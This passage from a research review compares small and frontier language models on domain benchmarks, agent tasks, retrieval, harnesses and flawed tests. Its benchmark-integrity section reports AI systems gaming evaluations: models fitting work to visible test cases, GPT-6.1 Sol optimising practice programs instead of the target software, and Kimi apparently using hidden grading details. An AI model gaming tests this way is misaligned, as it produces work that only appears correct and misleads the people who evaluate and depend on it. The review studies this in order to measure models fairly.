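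The trained model, Prospero, improved by 10.7 points overall on 250 questions written by fusion researchers. Its score rose from 32 to 52 out of 100 on questions that called for a physical explanation, but only from 19 to 23 on numerical calculations, where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 59. The training seems to have improved Prospero's knowledge of fusion more than its ability to calculate with that knowledge. The study tested only the combined training, so its results don't show which part produced which gain.

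Even the best models were unreliable here. Judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model.

In law, longer reasoning has had mixed effects. Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, tested nine small models on three legal benchmarks with five prompting methods. Asking the models to reason step by step helped them decide whether a contract supports a given statement, but made them worse at multiple-choice legal reasoning. Giving them a few worked examples helped more consistently.

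### Medical exams

The best small models now come close to much larger ones on some medical exams. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models the same 3,076 questions with identical prompts. The following scores are percentages of correct answers, and the gap is between the last two models:

| Test | Questions | MedGemma 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gap |
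|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 1,273 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 2.8 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 1,000 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 9.7 |
| PubMedQA (judging a study's abstract) | 500 | 74.8 | 80.8 | 78.0 | −2.8 |
| MedBullets (practice clinical cases) | 303 | 69.3 | 77.2 | 89.1 | 11.9 |

The 9-billion-parameter model beats the 87% that human experts score on MedQA. It does less well on MedMCQA, where most questions ask for a single fact from one of 21 subjects. On MedBullets it makes about twice as many errors as GPT-5.6 Luna.

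The small model's lead on PubMedQA could be due to chance. Models can find the evidence in the abstract they are given, which may partly explain why size makes so little difference. But the test also separates models poorly. All 14 scored between 74.8% and 81.6%, and GPT-4 had already scored 81.2% in 2023.

The study could have used a stronger model for comparison than GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost only about $2.90 per thousand questions. It did not test any Claude or Gemini model, so the gap to the best available model may be larger. The gap also depends heavily on which small model is tested. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on MedQA, 24 points below Qwen 3.5 9B, although the two are nearly the same size.

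Nananukul and Kejriwal found that smaller models trail larger ones by 8.7 points on average, but this does not measure the gap between small and frontier models. They paired two models from each developer, so the "smaller" group includes DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, and the "larger" group includes MedGemma 27B, which can run on a consumer graphics card.

They also removed the answer choices from 2,576 of the questions, asked for free-text answers, and used a model to mark them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the gap within the pairs grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Multiple choice may therefore make smaller models look closer to larger ones than they are, because a model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list when it could not have produced it.

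Shorter reasoning could be another reason for the wider gap. Counting the prompt, Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the answer choices and about 530 without them, while GPT-5.6 Luna went from about 1,600 to 490. The small model relied far more on written reasoning when it had the choices, and it dropped most of that reasoning in the free-text test.

### Patient histories

Questions about a patient's history are closer to clinical work than exam questions are, because the model has to find and connect information. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) uses long medical dialogues that cover several hospital admissions. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 had the best overall score. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest F1 on questions about a single admission, but a model judge rated its answers much lower when the evidence was spread over several admissions.

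On questions about single admissions, the small model had the higher F1, but GPT-5.1's overall lead came partly from its high judged accuracy on those same questions, so it is unclear which model was better. Size alone didn't determine performance on the harder questions, since Qwen3.5-9B did better than the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family on answerable questions that spanned admissions.

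With the Japanese clinical notes discussed earlier, by contrast, the models only had to pull stated facts out of individual notes.

### Law and finance

The evidence in law and finance is weaker because studies often compared small models with larger ones that were not at the frontier. In Vaddi's legal study, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters matched GPT-4o-mini in average accuracy and beat it at identifying what a court had decided. GPT-4o-mini is a budget model from 2024, so this result doesn't show whether small models can match frontier ones. More parameters did not guarantee better results among the small models, since the largest, with 9 billion, came last.

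*A Few Good Clauses* (2026) has a stronger design because it compares five frontier models and a small model trained on contracts using the same documents, prompt structure and scoring rules. But it tests only extraction, so it can't show whether a small model can also advise on what a clause means.

The finance exam results have a similar weakness. *RealFin* (2026) took questions from the CFA, an exam for investment analysts, and removed a condition from each to test how models handle missing information. On these English questions, DianJin-R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for finance, scored 88.3%, GPT-5.1-mini scored 89.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 89.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an old model by 2026, and GPT-5.1-mini is a cheaper member of its family, so the 1.3-point gap between DianJin-R1-32B and the top score is little evidence of how far small models trail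 the frontier.

The test may also be too small to separate good models. Every general-purpose model scored 81.82% on the original economics questions, which is what nine right answers out of eleven would give. Across the whole benchmark, general-purpose models did best and finance-trained models did worst.

Small models appear to be far ahead at labelling the sentiment of financial news sentences, but this classification task needs little expert knowledge. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 93.6% of 2,264 sentences correctly, while two small finance classifiers scored 99.7% and 99.9%. Scores this close to perfect may mean that the classifiers had trained on the same public sentences.

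### Can retrieval replace stored knowledge?

A common reply to the evidence on recall is that a small model can look facts up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If the small model lacked only facts, good retrieval should close the gap.

In the fusion study, retrieval closed about half of it. Radha and colleagues gave two retrieval systems to GPT-5.4 and to a model from Google's smaller Gemma 4 family, and tested both on the same 250 questions:

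| Retrieval system | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| URSA | 48.5 | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| Open Deep Research | 49.4 | 64.5 | 15.1 |

With retrieval, Gemma 4 gained about 14 points, mostly by making fewer critical physics errors. GPT-5.4 gained about one point, which is within the margin of error, presumably because it could already recall most of what the retrieved documents contained. About 15 points of the gap remained when both models had retrieval, and a lack of facts probably doesn't explain all of it.

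The exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain for two reasons. The models shared a retrieval system but may not have read the same documents. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three judges, although the judges weren't told which model wrote each answer and the final score was the median of their three scores.

A much more pessimistic result comes from Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*. Pandey first asked small models general questions without any documents, to separate those they could answer from those they couldn't. The models then got a passage containing the correct answer. On questions it had previously missed, Qwen2.5-7B now got only 14.6% right. It also lost 41.6% of the answers it had previously got right. Since it had originally known only 18.5% of the answers, the net effect was small:

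(0.815 × 14.6) − (0.185 × 41.6) ≈ +4.2 points

With passages from an ordinary search, accuracy fell by about 3 points.

Strict marking explains part of the poor result. Pandey required an exact match, and accepting wordy or partly matching answers would raise the result from 14.6% to about 21%.

The passages are probably a bigger problem. Pandey counted a passage as containing the answer if the words of the answer appeared in it. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so the article that answered a question would usually have been missing, yet 76% of the questions had a match. Many matches were probably coincidences, such as a passage that mentions "1912" in connection with something else. No model could answer from such a passage, so declining to answer would be the right response. Declining made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures.

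Pandey repeated the analysis without the 15% of passages that scored lowest for relevance and got nearly the same result, but if the coincidences were common, most would have remained. The study also didn't include a frontier model. Its more reliable finding is that an unhelpful passage can make a small model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model that it could ignore the passage made almost no difference.

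Vaddi's legal tests give some support to the view that small models make poor use of documents. Two search methods gave nearly identical accuracy, which Vaddi takes as a sign that the models, not the searches, were the limiting factor. However, both methods may have found equally useful passages.

*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found more encouraging results for small models. With well-designed retrieval, they could approach larger systems on questions about research papers, especially when the answer had to rest on cited sources. Size still mattered for complex reasoning and unfamiliar subjects, and long or cluttered passages hurt small models more. This is broadly consistent with the fusion results, where retrieval helped the smaller model a great deal but left it well behind.

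Retrieval also depends on some stored knowledge when a model has to choose its own search terms. Jackson and colleagues give the example of acronyms. A model that misinterprets one may search for the wrong thing, and even an excellent search engine will then return documents about another subject.

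## Why does the gap remain on long tasks with many steps?

A task such as repairing a program may need dozens of right decisions in a row, rather than the single right answer a question needs. One bad command can ruin an attempt that was going well. A small model that is nearly as reliable as a frontier model on each step can therefore fall far behind over the whole task.

### How small errors compound

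Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then

chance of success = *pⁿ*

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | about 13 steps |

These two models differ by 4 points on a single step and by 46 points over 20 steps. Raising the better model's per-step reliability to 99.5% would double the length in the last column. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) warns that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Short tests can also make a small model look almost as good as a frontier model that handles tasks five times as long.

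The formula is too pessimistic because it treats every error as fatal. An agent, meaning a model that acts in a loop and receives the result of each action, often gets an error message and can try again. If the 95% model repaired four out of five of its errors, it would match the 99% model and finish 20 steps 82% of the time. If it repaired half of them, it would finish 60% of the time. Repair works best where mistakes are easy to undo, which is true of a mistyped command but often not of a bank transfer.

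The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, but an agent that misreads a file early on may base every later step on that mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It concludes that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

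*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026; not the Huang of the Mastercard study) measured how errors compound on 105 terminal tasks, each with three to six parts that built on one another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the parts it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six parts, their success rates fell to 47% and 16%. The formula gives nearly the same figures, but this doesn't confirm the formula, because the per-part rates are geometric means and multiplying them together gives back the overall rate. The comparison included no small models.

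The number of steps in a task can be hard to determine. Developers usually report how many turns a model took, but Huang and colleagues told models their turn limit and looked for the lowest limit at which each task could still be passed. Of 296 solved tasks from automatically generated datasets, 94% needed three turns or fewer. In one dataset, developers had reported an average of 16.3 turns, but the typical solved task needed only one because a model could write all the commands as a single script. The *n* in the formula should therefore count only steps that have to wait for an earlier result. Among tasks that people had written or reviewed, those with more such steps had lower pass rates, even after allowing for the amount of work involved.

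### Reaching a solution in 32 attempts

Suvarna and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of small and large models on tasks of this kind. They compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two 9-billion-parameter models: Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 100 tasks in OpenThoughts-TBLite, the easier benchmark, and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every attempt started from a fresh copy of the environment.

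The small and large models failed in broadly the same ways. Both repeated steps that had already failed, ignored explicit instructions and checked their work poorly, but the small models did all three more often. These are partly failures to notice and fix errors, so they could make small models' errors compound faster.

To find out what caused the gap, Suvarna and colleagues separately measured how well models reach a correct solution, recognise one among several candidates, and predict before starting whether they will succeed.

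For the first, they used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts at a task were successful, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. A model that succeeds in 8 of 32 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 70%. With all 32 attempts, pass@32 is simply the share of tasks that the model solved at least once.

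These are the results on the easier benchmark, with error ratios calculated from the published scores:

| | 1 attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B | 17.7 points | 8.0 points |
| Tmax-9B's failures for each GLM-5.2 failure | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5.2's lead over Qwen3.5-9B | 30.8 points | 7.0 points |
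| Qwen3.5-9B's failures for each GLM-5.2 failure | 2.1 | 1.9 |

With more attempts per task, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B shrinks in percentage points, but the ratio of their failure rates grows. Tmax-9B fails 1.65 times as often as GLM-5.2 with one attempt, and after 32 attempts it has twice as many unsolved tasks, 16 against 8. That increase depends on very few tasks, since a count of 15 against 9 would lower the ratio to 1.67. For Qwen3.5-9B, the ratio falls slightly. The narrowing in percentage points is therefore much clearer than any trend in the ratio.

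On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B solved 31.5% of tasks with one attempt per task and 61.8% with 32, about the same as GLM-5.2 with one (62.3%). But if the attempts are equally long, 32 attempts by Tmax-9B take about seven times as much computation as one by GLM-5.2, because Tmax-9B uses 9 billion parameters per token and GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion.

GLM-5.2 is also only an open-weight stand-in for frontier models. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores given earlier were 87.4% for the best systems and 28.8% for the strongest small models, so the small models failed 5.7 times as often. In the experiment, Tmax-9B failed only 1.8 times as often as GLM-5.2. The study doesn't show how well the leading systems would have done on the other two measures.

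### Recognising a correct solution

A high pass@32 is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Some software comes with tests that show this. Otherwise a person or a model has to choose an attempt, and choosing well is a separate skill from solving the task.

To test it, Suvarna and colleagues gave all three models the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. The model acting as verifier read the commands and outputs of each attempt, wrote a short analysis and gave a score from 0 to 1. The attempt with the highest score was its choice. Picking at random would give Qwen3.5-9B's pass@1 and picking perfectly would give its pass@32, so these are the two reference scores for the gap recovered:

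| Verifier | Gap recovered, easier benchmark | Gap recovered, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks solved, easier benchmark | Tasks solved, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53% | 65% | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 31% | 45% | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 41% | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Random choice | 0% | 0% | 42.0% | 21.6% |

On the easier benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85% of the tasks in at least one of 32 attempts, but scored only 54.2% when it had to choose its own best attempt, about the same as Tmax-9B scored with one attempt. When GLM-5.2 chose instead, the score rose to 64.6%, still below the 72.8% that GLM-5.2 scored when it attempted each task once.

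On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes, so its final choice among them was no better than random. GLM-5.2 picked the correct attempt every time.

GLM-5.2 was also the best verifier when the attempts came from the other two models, but its lead varied widely. On the easier benchmark, it recovered 72% of the gap on Tmax-9B's attempts, compared with 22% and 23% for the small models. On GLM-5.2's own attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, it recovered 52% and Tmax-9B recovered 47%, a difference of less than 2 points in task success.

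The set-up may have made verification harder than it needs to be. Verifiers could only read the log, and the researchers cut the middle out of logs that were too long. A verifier that could run its own tests on the finished work might do much better, but it isn't clear whether small or large models would gain more.

### Predicting success

An agent that can identify tasks it is likely to fail can request help before wasting time or breaking something. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model only the task description and had it estimate its probability of success. They averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the model's actual success rate.

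All three models were overconfident. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance of success by 13 points on average, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the errors were 2 or 3 points larger. On one Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, both Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The study also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored 0.30 and 0.40.

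Predicting a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.25, and the small models' predictions were less accurate than that. GLM-5.2 did better than 0.25, but always predicting its own average success rate would have scored about 0.20. The larger model's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from estimating its overall success rate more realistically, and much less from predicting which tasks it will fail.

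### How the harness changes the score

The harness is the software around a model. It gives the model instructions, turns the model's replies into commands, returns the output, and may summarise the history when the text gets too long. If the harness requires a complicated reply format, a model can choose the right command but format it wrongly, so the command doesn't run.

Suvarna and colleagues ran the three models in four harnesses on the easier benchmark, three times each:

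| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 43.0% | 57.7% | 75.8% | 18.1 points |
| vanillux2agent | 43.1% | 55.1% | 79.7% | 24.6 points |
| OpenHands | 25.0% | 49.5% | 72.8% | 23.3 points |
| terminus-2 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 84.2% | 37.1 points |

The gap between small and frontier models is twice as wide in the terminus-2 harness as in the mini-swe-agent harness, with the same models and tasks. In terminus-2, a model has to send keystrokes to a live terminal in a structured format. Suvarna and colleagues think this format is harder for small models to follow. When each model uses the harness in which it scores best, the frontier lead is 26.5 points.

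The main experiments used vanillux2agent, a harness that its developers designed for small models and that tolerates formatting errors. GLM-5.2 scores 79.7% with that harness in the table but 72.8% in the 32-attempt experiment. The second figure comes from far more runs. If the first were used instead, Tmax-9B would fail 2.2 times as often as GLM-5.2 on a single attempt, and that ratio would fall with more attempts rather than rise.

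The harness also greatly affects frontier models' scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small set of software repairs in which GPT-5 scored 46% in one harness and 12% in another. On a related benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when run in the same harness.

A better harness doesn't always help the weaker model more. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared elaborate harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal one, on software repairs. Weaker models generally gained more from the elaborate harnesses, but DeepSeek-R1, an early model in its family, gained little. Later DeepSeek models gained more, but the newest again scored almost the same with both types, at 34.3 and 33.7. A model may need a certain level of ability to use a complex harness at all, while a very strong model hardly needs one.

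Very small models may not be capable enough to benefit from a harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which tests five harnesses on models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, describes earlier work in which models with 2 to 3 billion parameters sometimes did worse with a minimal harness than with a plain prompt. Some models of this size can't produce the reply format that a harness requires, so their scores are very weak evidence of whether they could do the task.

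Testing both models in the same harness makes the conditions equal, but can still favour the model whose usual behaviour suits that harness best. A comparison should therefore name the harness and ideally test both models in several.

### Operating phone apps

Phone apps add a different difficulty because the model has to read the screen and decide where to tap. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated versions of 17 apps, such as WhatsApp and Amazon. A program checked whether the app ended in the right state or the agent gave the right answer.

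They grouped the tasks by how many steps a person needed. The following table compares UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to operate screens, with Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best overall score:

| Steps a person needed | Tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gap | Claude's successes for each UI-TARS success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 282 | 30.1% | 58.9% | 28.7 points | 2.0 |
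| 6 to 10 | 140 | 22.9% | 54.3% | 31.4 points | 2.4 |
| 11 or more | 135 | 6.7% | 28.1% | 21.5 points | 4.2 |

The gap in percentage points is narrowest on the longest tasks, but only because both models usually fail them. Claude completes 38 of those 135 tasks and UI-TARS completes 9, so Claude's relative lead is about twice as large as on the shortest tasks. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, although longer tasks may also contain harder individual steps.

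UI-TARS often got stuck. It used up its limit of 50 actions on 226 tasks, while Claude ran out of actions on 33. Neither model completed any of the tasks on which it ran out. In 156 of its 226 runs, UI-TARS had performed the same action at least three times in a row, though repeating an action can be sensible if the screen changes.

When UI-TARS succeeded, it took 1.67 times as many actions as a person, while Claude took 1.98 times as many. This comparison slightly favors UI-TARS because it succeeded mostly on short tasks. *Fara-1.5* (2026) avoids this bias on web tasks by comparing only tasks that all three sizes of its model solved. Successful runs had nearly the same number of steps at every size, and the larger models kept a higher success rate only on unusually long runs. Small models therefore don't seem to need many more steps when they succeed.

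The two phone agents used different prompts and action formats, which may explain part of the gap between them. Model size also doesn't fully determine the scores, since UI-TARS scored 22.6% overall, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5 (22.8%) and more than Gemini 2.5 Pro (17.2%), an older frontier model.

*AgentFloor* (2026) found a less clear result on tool use. Gemma 4 26B matched or nearly matched GPT-5 on the simpler levels, consistent with the earlier finding that small models can do well at choosing a single tool. It was worse at planning 8 to 12 tool calls while obeying a set of constraints. But GPT-5 passed only 10% of those tasks, while an 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral 3 8B, passed 16%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both models failed most of these tasks, so the results can't establish how far apart they are. GPT-5 was also no longer at the frontier by 2026.

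### Handing hard cases to a larger model

If a small model can do most of the work, a system can use it by default and call a larger model when needed. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on a banking benchmark. The experiment adapted the instructions to each model, and in one configuration the system also passed difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar reports task success and the full cost of running the models at three budget settings, using tasks that played no part in adapting the instructions.

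An agent's performance can also depend on how its instructions and tools are set up. In *Tau² Benchmark*, Hejman (2025) rewrote the policies that an agent had to follow in a customer-service test, and GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 55% to 67.5%. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. One model ranked first when the harness included a reviewer (93.6%) and last when the model had to search for the policy (82.1%). The exact ranks are uncertain because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlapped.

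How much a hand-over saves depends on how often it happens and whether it happens in the right cases. In an invented set of 100 tasks, a small model solves 60 at 3% of the large model's cost, and the large model solves 90, including those 60.

| Tasks handed to the large model | Solved | Cost, compared with using only the large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3% |
| 40 chosen at random | 72 | 43% |
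| The 40 that the small model fails | 90 | 43% |

Choosing the right 40 tasks adds 18 successes at no extra cost. But the small models in the terminal experiment were poor at predicting their failures and at recognising them afterwards, so their own judgement is a weak basis for the choice. An external test or rule, such as a check that the account balance is correct, may work better.

In this example, a total budget of 7% would pay for only four hand-overs, far too few to match the large model. A system this cheap must therefore either get most of its successes from the cheaper model or hand over single difficult steps instead of whole tasks. Nambiar's routing of difficult situations could save money in the second way.

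The 7% in Nambiar's title covers only the cost of running the models, not the developers' time. Someone has to adapt the instructions again whenever the model changes, and for a bank with few requests, that work could cost more than the method saves. The method also depends on knowing which runs succeeded. A benchmark provides that information automatically, but a bank would need its own checks or staff to review conversations. Because Nambiar has an interest in his own method's success, an independent test that gave the frontier model equally careful instructions would be stronger evidence.

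## Can the test itself favour one side?

A comparison with equal prompts and equal budgets can still be unfair if the test is flawed. One model may have seen the questions during training. The official answers may be wrong, or another language model may have written them. The test may be too easy to separate the models, and a model judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Some of these faults help small models, some help frontier models, and some hide a real gap.

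### Questions the models have already seen

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and benchmarks are often posted online. A model that has memorised the answers can score well on questions it couldn't otherwise solve, a problem called contamination. In a milder form, called training towards a benchmark, developers train the model on questions that are similar to the test questions but not taken from the test.

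Contamination can raise a small model's score a great deal. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, 10.8 points more than the clean one. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 61.2%, so about 3,700 copied examples produced more than half as much improvement as the much larger clean set.

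Training on leaked test questions can also raise scores on tests that did not leak. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models, some of which were deliberately trained on benchmark questions. Scores rose by up to 17 points on CareQA, a healthcare test that was not among those benchmarks.

The actual extent of contamination is harder to establish. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found matches for 27.7% of MMLU, the general knowledge test, in a large collection of web text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) puts the share at 13.8%, based on a sample of 513 questions. But a given model may not have memorised a question that is on the web. The second study also rewrote 100 questions to refer to their subject indirectly, and accuracy fell by 7 points on average and by 19.8 points in law. Some of that drop may be because the new wording was harder, and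 the law figure probably rests on fewer than 20 questions.

If a model can recite a test, that is much stronger evidence that the test was in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four open-weight base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions in order, with the official answers and a typo from the original. It recited 96% of HumanEval, the coding test, and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% and 1%.

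The study then recalculated the scores with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it also misses any leaked question that a model didn't recite. The leak matters for small models too, because training one on a contaminated model's outputs may pass on some of the memorised answers.

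### Do small models gain more from contamination?

The usual way to check for contamination is to write new questions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. If the two sets are equally hard and a model does much worse on the new one, it has probably memorised the old questions or been trained to do well on them.

Results on newer questions are more useful here if they cover models of different sizes. Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues (2026), in *FINESSE-Bench*, compared models on three established public finance benchmarks and on a newer collection made up mostly of exam-style questions:

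| Model | Public benchmarks | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.1% | 68.9% |
| Fin-R1 (7B, trained for finance) | 85.7% | 56.5% |

Qwen3 8B is less than 2 points behind the much larger model in its family on the public benchmarks and 15 points behind on the exam-style questions. Its gap to Claude Sonnet 4.6 grows from under 6 points to almost 19.

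Training towards the public benchmarks would produce this pattern, but two other explanations are plausible. The exam-style questions are harder, so they may separate the models better. They also seem to need more stored knowledge. The public benchmarks ask about financial reports included in the prompt, and small models do best when the facts are in the prompt.

Fin-R1's result is more suspicious because the model is about the same size as Qwen3 8B and matches it on the public benchmarks, but scores 12 points lower on the exam-style ones. The gap may just mean that Fin-R1 is weaker on finance tasks unlike those it was trained on. The newer questions may also be contaminated, since they came from public websites.

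Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to specific benchmarks, so their real lag behind the frontier may be somewhat longer than its estimate of 6 to 12 months. However, larger models are typically better at memorising leaked text, as *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out, which could bias results in their favour.

Leaked tests can inflate large models' scores too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested two large open-weight models on 89 familiar programming tasks and altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, but Kimi's answers also seemed to draw on grading rules that it had never been given. On a task about harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it listed four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests.

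Leading commercial models also do better on cases they can see. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 frontier models long engineering tasks with some cases to practise on, then scored the finished work on both those cases and hidden ones. Scores were 18 points higher on the visible cases on average. The difference was 10 to 22 points for every model except Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points higher on the visible cases, enough to have lifted it from eighth place to fifth.

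The models fitted their work to the visible cases during the task itself, so this isn't contamination. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, sped up a programming language's practice programs instead of the software that runs them. Some hidden cases differed from the visible ones by design, but the gap was still about 11 points on tasks where both came from the same source. The study included no small models, so it can't show whether they would have fitted their work to the visible cases more.

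The evidence therefore doesn't support a fixed correction in favour of either side. Epoch AI's warning is plausible, especially for small models that score unusually well on one well-known benchmark, but researchers need to check both models in a comparison.

The best protection is to keep questions private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Lorenzo, Nicoletti and Pigott, 2026) released 24 of its 100 programming tasks and held back the rest. This protection is incomplete, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to its provider, whereas a small model can run offline.

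### Official answers written by a model

Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes have a strong model label the data instead. If the strong model labels both the training set and the test set, a small model can learn the strong model's mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them.

Suppose the labelling model, or teacher, is right on 90% of items. The scores would then come out like this:

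| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A student that copies the teacher exactly | 90% | 100% |
| A frontier model whose errors are unrelated to the teacher's | 95% | about 86% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 90% |

The student appears to be 10 points ahead of the perfect model when it is actually 10 points behind. A model that never trained on the teacher's labels cannot learn which wrong answers the test counts as correct.

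PG-Fiction, the fiction dataset in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, has this problem. GPT-4o labelled the dataset, and the small models trained on up to 95,000 of those labelled examples. The best literary model led GPT-5.4 by about 43 points on PG-Fiction, but by about 8 on the biographical dataset, which people labelled.

The advantage seems to come from training on the labels, not from being in the same family as the labeller. RoBERTa, the older classifier, was trained on GPT-4o's labels and scored 0.69 on the fiction dataset, about twice as much as GPT-5.4 (0.32) or Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.33). If the labels favoured other OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 should have beaten Claude Sonnet 4.6 there, as it did by 11 points on the biographical dataset.

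Some of the 43 points come from labelling habits the small model learned, rather than from GPT-4o errors it copied. The fiction dataset has many more of these habits to learn, because it has 137 relations and the biographical one has 9. In one passage about two portraits, the official label for "his father" and "his uncle" is siblings. A model that calls them relatives is also right, but the scoring program marks it wrong, and a model learns which answer to give through training.

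Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of the lead reflects a better understanding of fiction. People could label a few hundred of the test passages without seeing GPT-4o's answers, and researchers could then score every model against those labels. This would be fairly cheap, because the frontier models' replies are already public. Researchers could also follow the design of GRACE, the test of reasoning errors described earlier, which used model-written labels for training but human labels for the final score. A student model that copies its teacher's mistakes scores lower under that design, because its answers are checked against the human labels.

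### Wrong labels

Human labels contain mistakes too. If these are random, they make the gap look smaller. With two possible labels, a true accuracy of *a*, and a share *e* of the official labels flipped at random:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Wrong labels on a test with two possible answers can shrink the measured gap between models, because a model that gets an item wrong is marked right if the official label is wrong too. Suppose a frontier model's true accuracy is 98%, a small model's is 90%, and 10% of the labels are flipped. Their measured scores are 88.4% and 82%, so the measured gap is 6.4 points instead of 8.

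The ratio of error rates shrinks far more. The small model really makes five times as many errors, but on this test it appears to make only 1.55 times as many. The test also needs to be about 56% longer to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*), so if the error rate *e* is known, dividing by that factor recovers the true gap. Here, 6.4 divided by 0.8 is 8 points. With many possible labels, the gap shrinks less, to about 7.2 points, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label.

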